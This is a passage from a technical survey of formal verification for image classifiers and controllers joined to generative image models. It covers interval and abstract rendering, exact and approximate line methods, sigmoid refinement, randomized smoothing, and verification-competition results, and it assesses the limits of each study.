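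In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024) replaced exact images with interval images to handle larger regions. An interval image stores a lowest and a highest colour value for each pixel, covering everything the camera could see from a set of positions. A network verifier can take these ranges as its input set.

### Bounding every pixel of a Gaussian-splat scene

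*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes the same kind of bounds for scenes that a computer can learn from photographs. A Gaussian-splat scene consists of many soft-edged, partly transparent ellipsoids, called Gaussians, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To render a pixel, the renderer projects every Gaussian onto the image, calculates its opacity at that pixel, and blends the colours from front to back.

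The method propagates linear bounds through the renderer step by step, as bound propagation does for a network. Occlusion needs different treatment because a renderer normally sorts the Gaussians by depth, and a moving camera can change their order. For example, if a red and a blue Gaussian each have opacity 0.5 and either could be in front, the red one contributes 0.5 to the red channel when it is in front and 0.25 when it is behind. A bound based on sorted positions has to allow for red in each position, so it adds the two contributions and gets 0.75, a value that cannot occur.

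Li and colleagues avoid the sort by comparing depths in pairs. If Gaussian i has opacity a_i at the pixel, colour c_i and depth d_i, the pixel's colour is

$$\sum_i a_i c_i \prod_{j \ne i} \big(1 - a_j\,[\,d_i > d_j\,]\big)$$

The square bracket is 1 if j is in front of i and 0 otherwise. When the order is uncertain, the bracket may take either value, but each Gaussian still appears only once in the sum. The red channel in the two-Gaussian example is now correctly bounded by 0.5. In a three-Gaussian scene that Li and colleagues tested, the upper bound on one pixel's red value fell from 0.653 with sorting to 0.575 with pairs, and the highest value they found by sampling was 0.574. The formula compares every Gaussian with every other, so Li and colleagues process the image in small tiles and the Gaussians in batches to limit memory use.

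The results below give the gap between a pixel's lowest and highest colour, averaged over the image. A gap of 1.73 is the full distance from black to white. The sampled gap is computed from random camera positions, so it can only underestimate the true gap. Shifts are given in each scene's own units of length.

| Scene | Gaussians | Camera change, up to | Pixels | Run time | Proved gap | Sampled gap |
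|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.3 radians about one axis | 80 × 80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 along one axis | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 0.05 along one axis | 100 × 100 | 306 s | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 0.002 along each axis | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 0.001 radians about one axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

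Li and colleagues split the camera range into 60 parts for the bulldozer and 200 for the pine trees, and did not split it for the other three scenes. This helps explain why the bounds for the garden are much wider than what the camera sees.

They also compared their method with interval images on scenes originally made of triangles. On one city scene, their method took 105 seconds and interval images took 26 minutes. Their bounds on the worst pixel were usually tighter, but for the larger camera shifts their average gap was roughly two to five times as wide. Their claim that the speed-up preserves precision is therefore only partly true.

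These bounds are probably too loose for most image classifiers. By the same measure, a maximum-norm ball of radius 8/255, which is already hard to certify, has a gap of 0.11. Even the tree stump's gap, for a camera shift of 0.002, is slightly wider than that. Li and colleagues did not attach a downstream network. They leave to future work both closed-loop verification and neural radiance fields, which use a network to store the colour and density at each point in space.

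### Assumptions in written and learned image models

A written rule makes the meaning premise easy to check, but the images it produces can still differ from real ones. In the rotating-edge example, suppose the real edge lay 0.2 pixels further left, so that column 1 had a value of 0.2. If a camera with ideal square pixels rolled by 10.4 degrees, the pixel above the centre would record about 0.98. Interpolating from the original photograph gives 0.84, because the photograph does not show exactly where the edge was. The difference is more than four times the 8/255 radius. A certificate for digitally rotated images therefore does not automatically cover a camera that physically rolls.

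With a three-dimensional scene, the developer must also supply every object, the lighting and a model of the sensor. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), which computes certified estimates of a camera's pose, explicitly assumes that noise never switches off pixels along the edges of the target. An engineer can test this assumption on the actual camera. Nobody can list a learned generator's assumptions this way, because they are spread over its training images and weights. But a learned generator can reproduce rain, dirt and worn paint that no one has a formula for, which a hand-written scene leaves out unless someone adds them.

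Habeeb, Deka and colleagues cite a study by Fremont and others in which 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track. A proof about the simulated scene would not have ruled out the other 6.7%, which were safe in simulation but not on the track.

A scene reconstructed from photographs of a real place, such as the garden or the tree stump, falls between the two kinds of model. The rendering formula is written down and the camera's position has a definite meaning, but the position, shape, colour and opacity of every Gaussian come from training. The stored colours include the lighting on the day the photographs were taken, and parts of the scene that no photograph showed clearly may be wrong. Li and colleagues can vary the colours, positions and opacities within stated ranges, and did so for two trees, but someone still has to decide which ranges represent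 real changes.

Their results also show that verification can influence how the scene is modeled. Long, thin Gaussians made the bounds very loose, because the renderer has to invert a matrix that describes each Gaussian's shape. In one case, a change of about 1% in an entry of the matrix let an entry of its inverse range from 37.9 to 51.9. Retraining the scene with a penalty on thin Gaussians made the bounds much tighter. The retrained scene is a different model of the same place, so its match to the photographs has to be checked again.

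## Proving a property of a generator joined to a classifier

When a learned generator replaces a written rule, the latent region is usually still a simple shape, such as a line segment or a box. The generator usually maps this region to a complicated set of images, so the proof can be hard even when the latent vector has few dimensions.

### Why a straight latent line becomes a hard set of images

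Suppose a generator takes one latent number t between −1 and 1 and makes an "image" of two numbers. The classifier's margin m depends on both:

$$G(t) = (t,\ |t|), \qquad m(x) = |x_1| - x_2 + 0.1$$

Both functions are small ReLU networks, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Every generated image has x₂ = |x₁|, so the margin is always 0.1 and the property holds for every t.

The generated images form a V with its point at (0, 0) and its ends at (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Many verifiers over-approximate such a set with a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Any convex set that contains the V, even the smallest one (the convex hull, here the filled-in triangle), also contains (0, 1), the midpoint between the V's ends, where the margin is −0.9. The proof therefore fails whichever convex set the verifier uses.

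Linear bound propagation has the same problem. The lowest straight line that stays above |t| over the whole range is the constant 1, and the best lower bound it gives on the margin is −0.9.

Splitting the range at t = 0 solves the problem. For t between 0 and 1, both numbers equal t, so the images form a straight segment and the margin is t − t + 0.1 = 0.1. The other half works the same way. Each half is already convex, so no extra points need to be added to it.

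In the turning-head example of Mirman and colleagues, a convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a blur of two faces looking in opposite directions. The generator never produces this image, and the classifier may give it any label. The same difficulty appears in Mohapatra and colleagues' result about blends of rotated images.

A trained generator also bends in many places. Mirman and colleagues tested two verifiers, Zonotope and DeepZono, which use fairly precise convex sets, on 100 pairs of handwritten digits. Neither could prove anything about the images between the two digits of a pair, although a method that followed every bend gave exact answers.

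### ExactLine: finding every bend

When the latent region is a line segment, a verifier can find all the bends. ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) describe in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, cuts the segment into pieces on which the whole network acts as a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. It works through the layers in order:

1. A layer that only multiplies by weights and adds constants turns a straight segment into another straight segment. ExactLine computes where the two ends go.
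2. At a ReLU layer, a bend occurs wherever a coordinate changes sign. If coordinate i runs from Q_i to R_i, it reaches zero at a fraction −Q_i/(R_i − Q_i) of the way along. ExactLine keeps the fractions that lie between 0 and 1.
3. It cuts the segment at those points, applies the ReLU to every endpoint, and passes the pieces to the next layer.

Their toy example network takes a person's age and income, in thousands of dollars, and outputs a loan-approval score and an extra premium. The income rises linearly from 30 at age 20 to 50 at age 30. Along this line, before the ReLU, the score rises from −1 to 2 and the premium falls from 4 to −2. The score therefore reaches zero a third of the way along, and the premium two thirds of the way along. After the ReLU, the outputs at the start, these two points and the end are (0, 4), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 0), with straight lines between them.

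Any linear function of the outputs takes its lowest value at one of these four points. For example, the sum of the score and the premium is 4 at one end and 2 at the other, but drops to 1 at the second cut. For a classifier, the required class's lead over each competitor is a linear function of the outputs. If every lead is positive at both ends and at every cut, the property therefore holds along the whole segment.

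Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried ExactLine on a network that outputs turning advice for avoiding another aircraft. They varied the distance of an aircraft approaching head-on. Over most of one range of distances, the advice was a weak left turn, but ExactLine found a band within that range where it was a strong left turn. The sampled points they plotted for comparison missed this band.

The number of pieces can get large, but with l ReLU layers of d neurons each, it grows at most in proportion to dˡ. An earlier exact method that handles regions with more dimensions has a much larger bound of 2ᵈˡ. In practice, most neurons keep the same sign along the whole segment, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

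Generators are harder than classifiers in this respect. Mirman and colleagues point out that a better generator tends to produce more pieces, because its images follow a more intricate path. Each cut also uses memory. For a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, one cut point in the image layer consists of 12,288 numbers.

### ApproxLine: boxes around the short pieces

ApproxLine, Mirman and colleagues' verifier, follows some segments exactly and puts boxes around others. A box stores only the lowest and highest values for each coordinate, so one box can replace many segments.

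In the worked example, the generator's output is a path in two dimensions through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Its four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and each weight is the fraction of the latent line that maps to that segment. Two of the segments cross zero in the first coordinate, so the next ReLU layer splits each of them in half, leaving six segments. ApproxLine then covers the first five with a single box and keeps the long last segment. The box spans 0 to 1 in the first coordinate and 2 to 4.5 in the second, and its weight is 0.6, the sum of the weights of the segments inside it. Storing the box and the last segment takes four points instead of seven.

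The box is an over-approximation because it also contains points that are not on the path, such as (1, 3). In later layers, ApproxLine continues to split segments exactly and uses interval arithmetic for boxes.

At the last layer it adds up the weights to get guaranteed limits on the share P of the latent line that satisfies the property:

$$e + \sum_{j \in L} \lambda_j \;\le\; P \;\le\; e + \sum_{j \in U} \lambda_j$$

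Here e is the exact share of the line on segments, or parts of segments, that pass. The weight of box j is λ_j, L is the set of boxes wholly in the acceptable region, and U is the set of boxes at least partly in it. The gap between the limits is the total weight of the boxes that are only partly in the region. If every segment and every box passes, the property holds at every point of the line.

ApproxLine uses a heuristic to choose which segments to box. It considers only chains of more than 1,000 points and merges runs of short neighbouring segments within them. It favours short segments because a box around a long diagonal segment can add much more extra space. When the graphics processor runs out of memory, ApproxLine starts again with coarser boxes.

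### Turning heads and adding moustaches

The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". The generators were decoders with 32 or 64 latent dimensions and 74,128 neurons, which produced images of 64 by 64 pixels. The downstream network was an attribute detector with 24,676 neurons, so the composed network had nearly 100,000.

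Mirman and colleagues first took 100 pairs of photographs with matching attribute labels and asked how much of the latent segment between each pair gave the right attributes. Averaged over pairs and attributes, ApproxLine's upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart, and it took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory and random sampling often hit the 60-second time limit, so their bounds were much further apart.

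For the head-turning test, they trained four generators and encoded one photograph and its mirror image. None of the 40 attributes describes the direction of the head, so the detector should give the same answers along the whole segment between the two encodings. In the worst case, they proved this for 32 of the 40 attributes. In every failure, the detector's answer was wrong somewhere on the segment, so the bounds did not cause the failure. They also computed lower and upper bounds on the average share of the segment where the answer was correct. These bounds differed by less than 0.000003, and each computation took less than 50 seconds.

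Another test added a moustache to one face by moving its latent vector along a line segment, in a direction computed from the training images. The detector's answers provably stayed the same along the segment for 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young". Its answer for "no beard" was correct for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

These results are very precise, but they cover two networks and a single face, and they don't show which network is at fault when the detector's output changes. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a trusted generator to check a detector, a trusted detector to check a generator, or the method as a consistency test when neither is trustworthy. The results certify the detector only if the generator is trusted.

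Mirman, Hägele and colleagues renamed the verifier GenProve in the revised version of their paper, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021). Later researchers reused the line methods. The code in *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* (2023) connects both ExactLine and GenProve to GCert, a method that constrains how a generator's latent space behaves. Most formal verification methods still did not use generative models, according to *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal, 2023).

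### Sigmoid and tanh outputs

ExactLine and ApproxLine depend on the network being made of straight pieces. But most image generators end with an S-shaped function, which keeps every pixel value within a fixed range. The usual choices are tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\rho(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}}$$

The decoders in the face experiments end in a plain linear layer, which avoids the problem. Wu and colleagues, however, wanted to verify generators with sigmoid outputs. Their latent regions also have eight dimensions, so following a single line would not cover them.

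A verifier can bound a sigmoid between two straight lines, as it does a ReLU. If the bounds are too loose, splitting a ReLU at zero removes the error because each piece is straight, but a sigmoid is still curved after any split, so some error remains. Each pixel value in the generated image comes from its own sigmoid, so there are 784 for a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Bounding all of them finely from the start would make the problem too large for the solver.

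Instead, Wu and colleagues add detail only where a failed proof shows that it is needed. The general technique is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which engineers already used to verify other kinds of systems. Their version repeats four steps:

1. Replace each sigmoid with a lower and an upper straight line.
2. Ask an existing solver, Marabou, to prove the property. Marabou treats the ReLU layers exactly. If it succeeds, the certificate is complete.
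3. If it fails, it returns a counterexample, with a value for every neuron. Check whether each sigmoid's output in this counterexample matches its input. If they all match, the counterexample is real and the property is false.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is false. Tighten the bounds on sigmoids whose values don't match, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose a sigmoid's input v lies between 0 and 4. The straight line through the ends of the curve, which serves as the lower bound, has a height of 0.74 at v = 2. Marabou might return a counterexample with an input of 2 and an output of 0.76. The true output is 0.88, so the generator would never make that pixel so dark. The refinement replaces the single line with two that meet on the curve at v = 2. In general, if the false counterexample has input p, the new bound is

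$$h(v) = \rho(p) + \begin{cases} \beta\,(v-p) & v \le p \\ \gamma\,(v-p) & v > p \end{cases}$$

In the example, the slopes β and γ are 0.19 and 0.05. The new bound rules out the false counterexample, and the largest gap between the curve and the lower bound falls from 0.14 to 0.04.

Wu and colleagues give rules for choosing slopes that always keep the bound on the correct side of the curve, and they prove that two segments are enough to exclude any false counterexample. The method is therefore sound. It may still run forever, because no finite number of straight pieces can match a sigmoid exactly, so they set a time limit.

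The number of bounds added in each round also affects how many problems they can solve. They add at most 30 bounds in the first round and double the limit each round. With these settings, they solved all ten problems in a small test on digits. When they started with 50, they solved seven or nine, depending on how fast the limit grew. Giving every sigmoid finer bounds from the start certified smaller latent regions on all six pairs of networks they tested.

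### How much the refinement helps

Wu and colleagues trained a separate conditional VAE for each type of image change, following Wong and Kolter, whose theorems give conditions under which such a generator approximates the real changes. They looked for the largest latent radius δ they could certify around each of 100 images. With the smallest networks for sheared digits, the average δ was 0.104 with linear bounds alone, 0.139 when Marabou searched through the ReLU cases, and 0.157 with refinement as well. For fog on CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287.

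Most of the gain over plain bounds comes from branch and bound. Across the ten pairs of networks, adding refinement increased the average radius by only about 5% to 13% over branch and bound alone, and it usually took several times as long.

Refinement can help more in other settings. In a test with ordinary pixel norm balls and classifiers that use only sigmoid activations, adding refinement to a verifier called PRIMA raised the number of certified images from 57 to 96 on one network and by 7 to 13 on each of the other three.

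The broadest test covered ten types of change, with 100 correctly classified images for each and a limit of 20 minutes per image. These are the numbers of images that Wu and colleagues certified:

| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST digits | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
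| MNIST digits | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The numbers for shear, rotation and scale drop sharply as δ grows, while those for brightness, contrast and blur hold up fairly well. Each row has its own generator, and the meaning of δ varies between generators, so the table can't establish whether the classifier handles changes in brightness better than changes in shape.

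An image may lack a certificate because it has a real counterexample or because the verifier ran out of time. For shear at δ = 0.5, the verifier took 136 seconds on average, far below the limit, which suggests that most of the uncertified images had real counterexamples.

The certified regions also cover only a small part of what the generators can produce. If the latent numbers follow a normal distribution, fewer than one draw in 2,000 has all eight within half a standard deviation of the mean, the largest region δ = 0.5 allows. This figure understates the coverage if some latent numbers have little effect on the image. But even if only one number controlled the fog, the range would include just 38% of draws at δ = 0.5 and 8% at δ = 0.1.

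### Training on the modelled change

The classifier causes some of the failures, and training it differently can fix them. Wu and colleagues trained the same digit classifier in four ways and tested each version on shear, using 500 correctly classified images for verification. Adversarial training uses images that have been deliberately altered, with a limit on how much each pixel can change. Invariant risk minimization trains the classifier to use patterns that predict the label across different training conditions. Model-based augmentation trains it on images with the modelled change itself.

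| Training method | Accuracy on modelled shear | Certified at δ = 0.05 | Certified at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Model-based augmentation | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Knowing which change to expect clearly helps. All four classifiers got 97% to 98% of the ordinary test digits right, so that test would not have revealed the differences between them. Accuracy on sheared digits is not a reliable guide to the certified share either. Invariant risk minimization and adversarial training differ by less than one percentage point in that accuracy, but at δ = 0.1 adversarial training has twice the certified share.

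Model-based augmentation presumably uses the same model of shear in training as in the test, so the classifier can also adapt to that model's mistakes. A higher certified share therefore does not necessarily mean better performance on digits that people actually write at a slant.

### General nonlinear layers in current verifiers

Linear bound propagation works for any function that the verifier can enclose between two lines over a known range, including sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU. In 2022, however, verifiers lacked a good next step when those lines were too loose. On 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition, α,β-CROWN solved 29 and stopped on the other six before its time ran out. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that it had no further method to apply. They solved one more problem by adding their refinement, with PRIMA supplying the initial bounds.

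α,β-CROWN can now branch on general nonlinear functions as well as on ReLUs. It cuts a neuron's input range into parts and computes new lines for each part. In the earlier example, cutting the range from 0 to 4 at v = 2 gives the same two lower lines as the refinement, and it allows closer upper lines too. The cost is that each cut creates more subproblems, and a generator has a sigmoid for every pixel. How large a composed network this can handle depends on the generator's architecture and on the number of latent dimensions.

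### Proof, sampling and randomized smoothing

Although a share is a probability, ApproxLine's limits on it are as certain as a certificate for the whole region. For example, an unlucky sample cannot have made the 83.522% lower limit for "no beard" too high.

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If 10,000 random points on a latent segment all pass, one can be 99.99% confident that less than about 0.1% of the segment fails. That small part could still contain failures, like the band of strong left turns that the sampled plots of the aircraft network missed. Precise estimates also take many samples. If half the segment fails, estimating that share with a 99.99% confidence interval 0.002 wide takes nearly 4 million samples, which helps explain why sampling kept timing out in the face experiments.

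Randomized smoothing goes further than plain sampling, because it gives a guarantee for every point within a radius. Wong and Kolter used it with their learned perturbation sets. It replaces the classifier with a vote. Starting from a latent vector z, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s many times, runs the generator and the classifier each time, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, the vote gives the same answer at every latent vector within a Euclidean distance of

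$$r = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.99, the radius is 2.33s.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so in practice sampling gives a lower bound on p with, for example, 99.9% confidence. The radius then has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so it does not cover a car that runs the original classifier once per camera frame. A car that runs the vote must evaluate the networks many times per frame.

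The main advantage of smoothing is that it only has to run the networks, without bounding what happens inside them. It therefore works with sigmoids, tanh and very large generators, including many that are far too large for the exact and bound-based methods.

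## Which generators can be verified together with a downstream network

A verifier that proves bounds has to propagate the latent region through every layer of the generator and the downstream network, which randomized smoothing does not require. This is much harder for some generators than for others.

### What makes a generator hard to bound

The length of the latent vector matters most when the verifier splits the latent region into parts. Halving the range of every coordinate gives 16 parts for four coordinates, 1,024 for ten and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for 64. A verifier can save work by splitting only the coordinates that affect the output most, but a long latent vector may have many of them.

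A narrow latent region is easier to verify than a wide one because more ReLUs have inputs that keep the same sign across it, and those ReLUs need no approximation. For a smooth activation such as tanh, halving the input range also cuts the gap between the best straight-line bounds to roughly a quarter.

Small errors in the computed bounds can grow with depth. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, starting with both between −1 and 1. Rotation doesn't change the pair's length, but interval arithmetic puts a new upright box around the result at every layer, and each box is √2 times as wide as the last. After ten layers, the true range is −1 to 1, whereas the computed range is −32 to 32. Linear bound propagation avoids this error because it treats linear steps exactly, but it still adds some slack at each nonlinear layer, which later layers can magnify.

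Image size determines how many outputs the verifier has to bound. A greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels requires 128 outputs, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels requires 786,432.

Finally, sigmoid and tanh are harder to bound than ReLU. Products of two quantities that both depend on the latent vector are harder still, because the verifier has to track how the two vary together.

### Fully connected decoders and distilled copies

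The easiest generator to verify is a small fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The only sources of error are the ReLUs and the function that produces the pixel values. Ma and colleagues used this design for their aircraft and driving experiments. Their generator has four layers, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer and a tanh output. It takes the vehicle's state and ten latent numbers and produces 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images.

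A developer who already has a better but larger generator can try distillation, which trains a small network H to copy the outputs of a larger one, G. A typical training objective is

$$\min_H\ \mathbb{E}_{s,z}\,\|H(s,z) - G(s,z)\|^2$$

where s is the given quantity, such as the aircraft's position. Katz and colleagues did this for the runway problem in 2021. Their original generator was a convolutional GAN, and they copied it into a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 256 units so that a verifier could handle it.

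The certificate then concerns f(H(s,z)), and it proves nothing about the original generator. For any real image x, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x - H(s,z)\| \le \|x - G(s,z)\| + \|G(s,z) - H(s,z)\|$$

Even if the GAN came within ε of every real image, the copy might not. Its extra error could be as large as the biggest difference between the two networks, and training only makes the average difference small. Suppose the copy is perfect for 99% of latent vectors, but for the other 1% it leaves out a one-pixel dash of the centre line that should be 0.5 brighter than the runway. The mean squared error over 128 pixels is then only about 0.00002, but the largest pixel error is 0.5, about 16 times the radius of 8/255 that is already difficult to verify.

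Proving a limit on the difference between the original GAN, G, and its distilled copy, H, would require bounding G, which distillation was meant to avoid. It is simpler to ignore G after training and compare H directly with camera images. Comparing G with the images would not show how closely H matches them.

The runway network is easy for current verifiers. One of the annual competition's benchmarks joins the runway generator to its controller, forming a network of roughly 200,000 parameters. For each problem, a verifier must determine whether the controller's output stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula. Ladner and colleagues report that nine of the twelve tools listed for this benchmark in 2026 solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

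### Convolutional GANs in the verification competition

A convolution applies the same small set of fixed weights at every position in an image. This is linear, so it adds no error of its own. Batch normalization, which rescales the values in each channel, is also linear once training has fixed its scale factors. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs between these layers, because a convolutional generator has so many. One layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values contains 65,536 neurons, while all the hidden layers of the runway copy combined contain 1,024. The largest decoders in the line-segment experiments of Mirman and colleagues had about 74,000 neurons, but their latent regions had only one dimension.

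The competition's cGAN benchmark tests larger networks. Its generator takes five numbers, the distance to a car ahead and four latent coordinates, and produces a camera image of the car. A discriminator predicts whether the image is real and estimates the distance. The property holds if this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator while all five inputs vary over small ranges. The benchmark has eight networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some convolutional and some with attention. The images are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

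The discriminator takes the place of the downstream network here. Because its developers trained it together with the generator, a proof shows that the two networks agree about the distance, but both could be wrong about a real photograph.

The 2025 results are from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 results are from Ladner and colleagues. Each year had 21 problems. The organizers count timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers together, so the "unsolved" figures below include all three.

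| Tool | 2025: proved / refuted / unsolved | 2026: proved / refuted / unsolved | 2026: penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 9 / 12 / 0 | 8 / 12 / 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | not listed | 8 / 12 / 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 9 / 12 / 0 | 8 / 11 / 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 9 / 12 / 0 | 4 / 12 / 5 | 0 |
| NNV | 5 / 11 / 5 | 0 / 11 / 10 | 0 |
| CORA | not listed | 0 / 7 / 14 | 0 |
| n2v | not listed | 0 / 6 / 15 | 0 |
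| nnenum | 7 / 10 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 20 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 9 / 10 / 2 | 9 / 10 / 0 | 2 |
| Agate | not listed | 0 / 0 / 3 | 18 |

The lower scores in 2026 don't show that the tools got worse. The competition tightened its rules for accepting counterexamples, and the benchmark's problems may have changed when it was renamed from cgan-2023 to cgan2026.

Three tools solved every problem in 2025, on networks of up to 68 million parameters, but more than half of those answers were counterexamples. A tool can find a counterexample just by running the network on a well-chosen input, so these answers are little evidence of how well it can bound a large generator. The published totals also don't break the proofs down by network, so they don't establish that any tool proved a property of a generator with 68 million parameters.

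The tools differ more clearly in their proofs. In 2026, NNV found 11 of the 12 counterexamples but proved nothing, even though the time limits averaged about 17 minutes per problem. Kaulen and colleagues describe SobolBox, which appears to have the most proofs, as a sampling tool whose "property holds" verdicts are unsound. Its two penalties in 2026 were presumably for the two counterexamples it missed.

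### Generators with attention

Attention lets each part of an image use information from every other part. The network divides the image into patches and computes three vectors for each patch: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for patch i is a weighted average of all the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}$$

Both steps are hard to bound. In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies changing values by fixed weights. In attention, the queries, keys, values and attention weights w can all change with the latent vector, so the verifier has to bound products of changing quantities as well as exponentials and a division.

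For example, suppose there are two patches, both with the value 10, and the two scores in the exponents each range from −0.5 to 0.5. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The weights always add up to 1, so the output is always 10. But if the verifier tracks only the separate range of each weight, it can only bound the output between 5.4 and 14.6. Better bounds keep some of the link between the weights, but in a generator with many attention layers, that link can be lost at many points.

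Ordinary image classifiers with attention show how difficult this can be. The competition has a benchmark of two such classifiers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Its proposers deliberately gave them only two or three layers. They also replaced layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalization. The problems use pixel norm balls of radius 1/255. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties, and the next best tool proved 83. (The proposers had filtered out problems that were very easy or had a counterexample that a standard attack could find.)

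These attention classifiers are far smaller than the networks in the cGAN benchmark, but in 2025 α,β-CROWN solved every cGAN problem and left 75 of the attention problems unsolved. This is probably mainly because an attention classifier has 3,072 pixel inputs and a cGAN network has five. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a composed network can be verified.

### Invertible flows

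A normalizing flow builds an image through a series of invertible steps, so every image has exactly one latent vector. A common step splits its input into two halves, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

$$b' = b \cdot e^{s(a)} + t(a)$$

where s and t are ordinary networks. Since a is unchanged, the flow can compute s(a) and t(a) again and recover b exactly. For this purpose s and t don't need to be invertible themselves.

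A flow has no inversion error, which is a big advantage when applying a certificate to a particular photograph. The disadvantage is that its latent vector has as many numbers as the image, or 12,288 for a 64 by 64 colour image. The developer would therefore have to restrict the latent region to a few chosen directions before splitting it could help.

The exponential and the product also loosen the bounds. If s(a) ranges from −1 to 1, one step can multiply b by anything from 0.37 to 2.72. After eight such steps, a verifier that bounds each factor separately must allow for a factor of about 3,000, even if large factors in some steps always come with small ones in others. Some flows leave out the exponential and only add t(a). If t is computed by ReLU networks, such a flow is piecewise linear, like a ReLU decoder, but it still has the long latent vector. The cGAN benchmark includes no flows,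 so it provides no comparable result for their size.

### Diffusion models and a single denoising pass

An ordinary diffusion model is hard to verify because it runs its denoising network many times. With 50 steps and a 30-layer denoising network, the composed network has 1,500 layers, not counting the downstream network. If each step made the computed ranges 20% too wide, they would be about 9,000 times too wide after 50 steps. Two other obstacles are the long vector of starting noise, which makes splitting the input impractical, and the attention layers in many denoising networks.

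Ma and colleagues tested a much simpler version, which denoises only once:

$$G(s,z) = \psi(z) - \phi\big(s, \psi(z)\big)$$

The network ψ turns a short latent vector into a noisy image, and φ estimates the noise in that image for a vehicle in state s. Subtracting the estimate from the noisy image gives the finished image. This avoids repeated steps and a long latent vector.

The formula is still awkward to verify because the noisy image appears in it twice. If one of the image's pixels varies between 0 and 1 and φ removes exactly this variation, the finished pixel never changes, but a verifier that bounds the two terms separately would compute a range of −1 to 1 for it. Linear bounds can cancel the two terms only to the extent that the bounds follow φ closely.

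In the flight simulator, the controllers trained with the conditional GAN earned higher rewards than those trained with the diffusion variant, and their proved safety bounds were also better. This is weak evidence about diffusion models in general. Ma and colleagues trained separate controllers with the two generators, so the weaker bounds could come from a worse controller rather than a generator that is harder to verify. The diffusion variant also generates images in a single pass, without the repeated refinement that makes ordinary diffusion images so realistic.

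### Proofs at 16, 32 and 64 latent dimensions

The clearest measurements of latent dimension come from research on wireless communication. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) studied a system that compresses an image into a short code, transmits and decodes the code, and classifies the result. The decoder and classifier form a composed network. The images are small (28 by 28 pixels in greyscale or 32 by 32 in colour), and the whole system has about 160,000 parameters.

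The property is that the classification stays the same when the original image is blurred and noise is added to the transmitted code. Le and colleagues trained versions with codes of 16, 32 and 64 numbers and tested each on 300 problems with two verifiers:

| Code length | NeuralSAT: proved / refuted / timed out | α,β-CROWN: proved / refuted / timed out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 / 105 / 45 | 98 / 107 / 95 |
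| 32 | 13 / 95 / 192 | 13 / 98 / 189 |
| 64 | 1 / 94 / 205 | 1 / 91 / 208 |

NeuralSAT's share of proved properties fell from half to one in 300. Almost all of the lost proofs became timeouts, and the number of counterexamples fell slightly. These results show that systems with longer codes are harder to verify, but those systems may be just as robust or more so. The results therefore don't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that systems with short codes are more secure, or their description of the 64-number version as more vulnerable.

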